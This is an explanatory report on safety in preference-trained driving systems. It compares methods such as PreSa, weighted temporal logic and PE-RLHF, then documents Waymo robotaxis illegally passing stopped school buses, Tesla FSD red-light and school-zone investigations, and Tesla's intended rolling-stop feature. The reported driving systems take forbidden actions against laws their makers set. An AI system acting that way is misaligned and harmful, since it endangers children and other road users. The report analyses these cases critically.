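### What PreSa achieved

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks. Nine involve driving in MetaDrive, on easy, medium and hard roads with three levels of traffic. The others involve robots or simple vehicles that must, for example, reach a goal, run or fly in a circle. For each task, a program used the known rewards and costs to label 10,000 pairs of clips. These are the averages for the nine driving tasks, where a cost of 1 is the limit:

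| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying safe clips only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| One label for clips that are both safe and preferred | 0.00 | 0.09 | 9 of 9 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted to these tasks | 0.37 | 1.25 | 1 of 9 |
| PreSa | 0.32 | 0.51 | 9 of 9 |
| CDT, which knows the true rewards and costs | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |

Of the methods that learned from labels, PreSa best balanced reward and cost. The two methods with lower costs earned almost no reward, and it is easier to keep a car safe when it doesn't also have to earn reward.

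Results outside driving were less even. PreSa stayed under the limit in 15 of the 21 tasks in a suite called SafetyGym, but its average cost was 1.23. A hopping robot's cost reached almost six times its limit. The limits are also lenient, allowing a total cost of 10, 20 or 40 per run in another suite.

Wrong safety labels did much more damage than wrong preferences. In a task with a rolling ball, flipping 30% of the safety labels raised the cost from 0.09 to 1.49, while the cost was 0.06 with 30% of the preferences flipped. DROPJ, which asks judges for reasons, showed a similar pattern. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on checking the safety labels.

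The researchers then used human feedback for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People judged task completion, safety and overall quality in separate rounds, with the clips in a new order each time. People evaluated the finished policies by watching drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Training | Safe at the intersection | Safe on the U-turn | Average |
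|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Comparisons of overall quality only | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | 70% | 55% | 63% |

Evaluators also preferred PreSa for task completion. These figures only weakly support asking about safety separately. Each method produced ten drives per task in each of three training runs, or 60 in all, so the gap between 85% and 77% is about five drives and could be due to chance. PreSa also learned from more feedback than the method that used only overall comparisons. About one in seven of PreSa's drives was still unsafe.

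### Preferences among legal plans

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives preferences a narrower role. Engineers write the traffic rules as a formula, and people's comparisons affect only how a program ranks the plans that satisfy it. In the paper's example, some drivers prefer to roll through stop signs, which is illegal, and the method should not learn this from them.

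The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each trajectory has a robustness value for a rule, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For a rule that must always hold, robustness is the smallest margin at any moment. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their values.

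In the weighted version, the program multiplies each margin by a positive weight before it takes the smallest. Suppose a car must stay behind a line at the school bus and keep below a set speed as it approaches:

| Plan | Margin to the line | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach slowly, stop near the line | 1 m | 4 m/s | 1 | 4 |
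| Approach faster, stop further back | 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 | 2 |
| Creep past the line | −2 m | 6 m/s | −2 | −10 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the two legal plans, so the weights can represent a rider's taste. But the weights are positive, so multiplying by them never changes a sign. A plan that breaks the formula therefore can't score higher, under any weights, than one that satisfies it with some margin.

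The program looks for weights that reproduce as many of a person's choices as possible. In the main version, it tries 1,000 random sets of weights. No weights can reproduce a preference for an illegal plan over a legal one, so the program fits the person's other choices as well as it can. This gives strict protection against bad judges, who can influence the car's style but can't change the rule.

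Some rules need special treatment because a car can't satisfy them by a margin. A car either stops fully or it doesn't, so its robustness for "speed is zero" can never be positive. Karagulle and colleagues replace such a condition with a signal that equals plus infinity if the condition holds and minus infinity if it doesn't. An engineer could treat a bus's flashing lights the same way.

In each of two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, eight people compared 50 pairs of legal trajectories. On pairs kept out of training, the method predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for a Bradley–Terry model. The safety restriction therefore didn't make the predictions worse, at least in this small study.

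A second test used one participant's answers at the stop sign. The researchers paired legal trajectories with illegal ones and counted how often each method ranked the legal one higher. A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard program for sorting data into classes.

| Method | After training on legal pairs only | After also seeing 50 legal–illegal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | 100% | 100% |
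| Bradley–Terry model | 40% | 87% |
| SVM | 31% | 100% |

Temporal logic scores 100% by construction. The results for the other two methods are more informative. Both did worse than chance when their training data contained no violations. Adding fifty examples of violations helped them greatly, but the Bradley–Terry model still ranked the illegal trajectory higher in 13% of the test pairs.

The guarantee covers only how plans are ranked, so the planner must supply at least one legal plan. If every plan breaks the formula, the car's choice depends on the weights. Suppose one plan ends 2 metres past the line, and another stays behind it but exceeds the speed limit by 3 metres per second. If both rules have a weight of 1, the plans score −2 and −3, so the car crosses the line. If the line rule's weight is raised to 5, the scores are −10 and −3, so the car speeds. The rider's preferences about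 legal driving would then determine which law the car breaks. Engineers could avoid this by using ranked rules whenever no legal plan exists.

Karagulle and colleagues had not yet built the learned formula into a controller. They found that even 50 comparisons could overwhelm participants, and planned to ask for fewer by actively choosing which ones to present. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) applies the same kind of logic to robotics and Formula 1.

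### A traffic model behind the supervisor

A supervisor who takes over can make mistakes too. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) presents PE-RLHF, which substitutes a conventional traffic model when the supervisor drives badly. PE-RLHF is less strict than the temporal-logic method because the traffic model provides an alternative action but doesn't forbid any.

The learned policy drives when nobody intervenes. During a takeover, the program estimates the long-term value of the supervisor's action and of the traffic model's action. The car takes the supervisor's action if that action's estimated value is higher by at least a small threshold, and otherwise takes the traffic model's action. The policy then learns from whichever action the car took, using proxy values like those in the earlier takeover studies.

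Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a roadblock. The supervisor takes over and steers into the left lane, which the program allows. The supervisor then drifts towards the edge, and the program switches to the traffic model before the car leaves the road.

One part of the traffic model, the intelligent driver model, sets the acceleration:

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\eta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

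Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*<sub>0</sub> its desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the speed at which the car is closing that gap. The desired gap *s*\* grows with *v* and Δ*v*, and also depends on a standstill distance *s*<sub>0</sub>, a time gap *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and a comfortable braking rate *b*.

For example, suppose a car with a desired speed of 15 metres per second is approaching a stationary bus at 10 metres per second. With η = 4, *s*<sub>0</sub> = 2 metres, *T* = 1.5 seconds, and *a* and *b* both 2 metres per second squared, the desired gap is 42 metres. The car still accelerates at about 1.1 metres per second squared when it is 84 metres from the bus, but at 30 metres it brakes at about 2.3 metres per second squared.

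The other part, MOBIL, decides on lane changes. It takes the acceleration the car would gain, adds the change in acceleration for the drivers behind multiplied by a politeness factor, and changes lane if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the school bus and the neighbouring lane is clear ahead. The car could accelerate at 1.6 m/s² in that lane instead of braking at 2.3 m/s², a gain of 3.9 m/s². If a driver behind in that lane would lose 1 m/s² and the politeness factor is 0.5, the total is 3.4 m/s². With a threshold of 0.2 m/s², the car changes lane and passes the bus.

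The choice of conventional model matters a great deal in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that the supervisor and traffic model together earn at least as much expected reward as the traffic model alone, but the traffic model has no rule for school buses. If a supervisor correctly brakes for one and the value estimate gives more weight to lost progress, the program would replace the legal action with an illegal one.

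The proof also depends on accurate value estimates. The program learns these beforehand from human or expert driving, so they may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Huang and colleagues average several networks to reduce such errors. Even with perfect estimates, the theorem concerns only expected reward, which can rise while violations become more frequent. It also applies to the mixture of supervisor and traffic model used during training, not to the finished policy, which drives without either.

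Huang and colleagues report that their policies outperformed earlier methods in simulation on safety and efficiency, even when the human feedback was poorer. The policies, like the car on the Tianjin campus, receive no input that shows flashing lights.

Engineers could add a run-time filter to any of these designs. All of them act only during training except temporal logic, which can only rank the plans it receives.

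| Design | Source of the preferences | Source of the safety signal | When it acts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | A program, from PDM scores and recorded human drives | Engineers, through the scoring rules | Training | None on violations |
| Plackett–Luce rankings | A program that alters a simulated expert's actions | Researchers, through risk levels | Training | None on violations; the added term only discourages the loss of safe actions |
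| Safe RLHF | People who compare answers for helpfulness | People who compare answers for harm and label them | Training | Average learned cost under a limit, if training succeeds |
| PreSa | People who compare clips for task completion | People who label the same clips safe or unsafe | Training | Average fit to the safety labels above a threshold, if training succeeds |
| Weighted temporal logic | People who compare legal clips | Engineers, through a formula | Whenever a program ranks plans | No plan that breaks the formula outranks one that satisfies it with some margin |
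| PE-RLHF | A supervisor who takes over | A traffic model | Takeovers during training | Expected reward no lower than the traffic model's, if the value estimates are accurate |

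## Red-line violations by cars on public roads

In 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. US regulators have also investigated reports that Tesla cars ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road while their automated driving system was on. These traffic laws are long-standing and well known, so the cases show that a car can break a rule its makers knew about.

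### The first violations and the recall

Atlanta Public Schools reported six cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one from 22 September. A Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed near the children and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the bus.

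According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that it kept a safe distance from the children. This explanation accounts better for the start of the manoeuvre than for the end, when the car drove past the stop arm.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. It had only one report, but with Waymo's cars covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. By 20 November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the district saying that in one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still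 in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release dated 20 August changed how its system predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars already had features that stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed.

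Two rules conflicted, and the car followed the less important one. The remedy reversed their order, so staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out now takes priority over keeping out of other vehicles' way. In a rulebook like nuTonomy's, an engineer would have had to choose the order in advance or leave the two rules unranked. It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo's engineers wrote the original priority into the software or a network learned it.

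This fault can't explain all the violations. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but Atlanta's first case was in May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin district's police had cited its cars 20 times by 1 December. At least eight of the Austin citations therefore had some other cause, or one that Waymo had not yet identified.

### Violations after the update

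Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district complained of five violations that month after Waymo had announced an update. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet.

That excuse doesn't apply to the 1 December incident. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it. On 19 December another car slowed but apparently did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026).

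The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it. At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on an undivided Austin street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after.

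Here the car stopped correctly, detected that it might be facing a loading school bus, and requested help from a human agent, whose answer was wrong. A hard constraint against passing a bus with active signals would not have prevented the violation if the software relied on the agent's answer about whether the signals were active. One stricter design would let an agent's answer keep the car waiting but never release it while the cameras still detect flashing lights. The car would then sometimes wait behind a bus unnecessarily.

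NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance on 3 December, almost six weeks earlier. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency wanted to know when the car or an agent may decide to go past a stopped school bus. The request also defines the forbidden conduct in four parts:

- passing a bus that is getting ready to load or unload, for example as its stop arm begins to move;
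- passing while passengers get on or off;
- passing as loading or unloading comes to an end;
- passing at any time while the stop arm is out.

A run-time filter that tested only for a fully extended stop arm would allow some of the conduct in the first three parts. A filter that tested for flashing red lights could produce a different result, depending on when the bus driver switches them on. Engineers therefore have to decide exactly when the prohibition begins and ends, even for a rule this familiar, and the car has to track the bus's state throughout.

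### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall fixed the defect and look for the causes of later incidents. The query is not a finding against the company. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents from the public.

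Without that total, it is hard to tell how well the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after the fix lasted up to a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped. The Austin figures suggest that the rate did drop at first. Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) that the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 23 by late January. That is four more in about two months, though the schools were closed for part of that time.

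Still, the violations continued. The Austin and Atlanta districts had together recorded 25 by 20 November. If NHTSA counted all of those, at least roughly 25 more must have occurred after that date.

Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Cars are cited only when a camera or an officer catches them, so a period without citations may still include illegal passes. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure that would resolve much of this uncertainty. If Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since March without an illegal pass, one could be about 95% sure that they illegally pass fewer than one in a thousand.

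### Tesla's red lights and school zones

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and then crashed into other vehicles. Other reports described cars on the wrong side of the road.

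By December NHTSA was looking into 62 complaints. It later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). Electrek still listed the investigation as open in spring 2026, when NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust.

Tesla argues it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself. But many drivers involved in accidents told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. If a car enters an intersection on red before its driver can react, a method that learns from takeovers, such as proxy value propagation, would count the violation as good driving. NHTSA's public documents don't show whether Tesla trains its system this way.

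In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October, it opened a file to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 of these robotaxis and mentions no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three videos from social media. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

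These are only allegations so far, but they show why a speed limit is harder to enforce in software than it looks. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while a beacon is flashing, so a car could read the number on the sign correctly and still break the law because it doesn't know the limit is in effect.

### A violation built in on purpose

The rolling stop is different because Tesla intended it. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars whose FSD software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only under certain conditions, including that it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and switched it off with a software update.

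Many human drivers also roll through stop signs at empty intersections, where it is fairly safe. Karagulle and colleagues wanted to keep cars from learning this habit from their riders. Tesla's car, however, had explicit conditions for when to roll through, and those conditions contradicted the law. A run-time filter that enforced them would have approved every rolling stop that met them.

### What developers disclose about training

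The public record doesn't show whether better training could have prevented any of these violations, because it describes what the cars did and, in Waymo's recall report, which priority went wrong, but not how the companies trained the policies. The companies' own descriptions are more general.

In its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo says it trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Another model, the "critic", identifies poor driving in road records, and engineers turn its findings into new training examples. The system also checks planned trajectories in the car. Waymo has a dataset of human-rated trajectories, but this doesn't show that the company tunes its robotaxis on such ratings.

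Tesla puts more weight on learning from data. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from examples of driving. His argument is close to the case for learning from human preferences, although these examples are demonstrations rather than comparisons.

Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, combines the two approaches. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that explains its decisions in words. Nvidia first trained the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and make its actions match that reasoning. Much of the feedback came from another AI model rather than people. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia also runs a conventional driving program alongside the learned one as a safeguard.

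None of these accounts explains how a particular policy learned to respond to school buses or red lights, so Waymo's violations don't prove that either preference learning or constraints fail. If Waymo's trajectory checks were already running in the autumn of 2025, they did not prevent the illegal passes. The checks may have lacked the school-bus rule, received wrong information about the bus, or ranked the rule too low. The wrong answer from Michigan and the mistaken prediction about blocking the bus would each have misled a car whether it was trained on preferences or held to a constraint.

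### Injury rates or individual violations

Waymo has usually answered its critics with injury statistics. It says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo also says that nobody was hurt in the school-bus incidents. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says that it outperforms human drivers around school buses, and points out that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin.

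The school-bus law is meant to protect children. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road during school hours could put some passengers into more dangerous cars. A regulator that considered only the number of violations might therefore make the streets less safe.

But an injury rate is a very poor measure of a rare offence that usually injures no one. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, the 25 passes recorded by 20 November would add 0.0025 expected injuries, too few for any fleet statistic to detect. Judging the fleet by its injuries works like a cost limit, because good driving elsewhere can offset the passes.

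The comparison with human drivers also needs a count of encounters. Waymo says its cars deal with thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, they met about 40,000 in twenty school weeks. By late January the two districts had recorded 32 violations, or about one for every 1,250 encounters. This is a rough guess, since many of the buses may not have been stopped and other cities may have missed some violations. Nobody can say whether human drivers, with more than 10,000 violations, have a higher rate without knowing how often they meet a stopped bus in Austin.

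A software defect can also affect a whole fleet, whereas one human driver passing a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do it. Waymo's recall report estimates that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect, so any of them could have made the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo updated all of them within two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

Who collects the statistics also matters. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office cited a Reuters investigation and called Tesla's evidence that FSD is far safer than human driving weak and misleading. Outsiders can check a bus-camera video more easily than a company's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had.

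The two standards can even give opposite results. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, whether the car's intended behaviour in school zones complies with the speed limit. The collision counts in Waymo's injury rate whatever NHTSA finds, but the illegal passes in Austin don't.

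The injury rate is the better measure of whether robotaxis make a city safer overall, while the number of illegal passes per stopped bus is the relevant measure of whether a car obeys a red line. Waymo seems to have given some weight to both. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, then decided on 2 December 2025 to recall the software even though nobody had been hurt.
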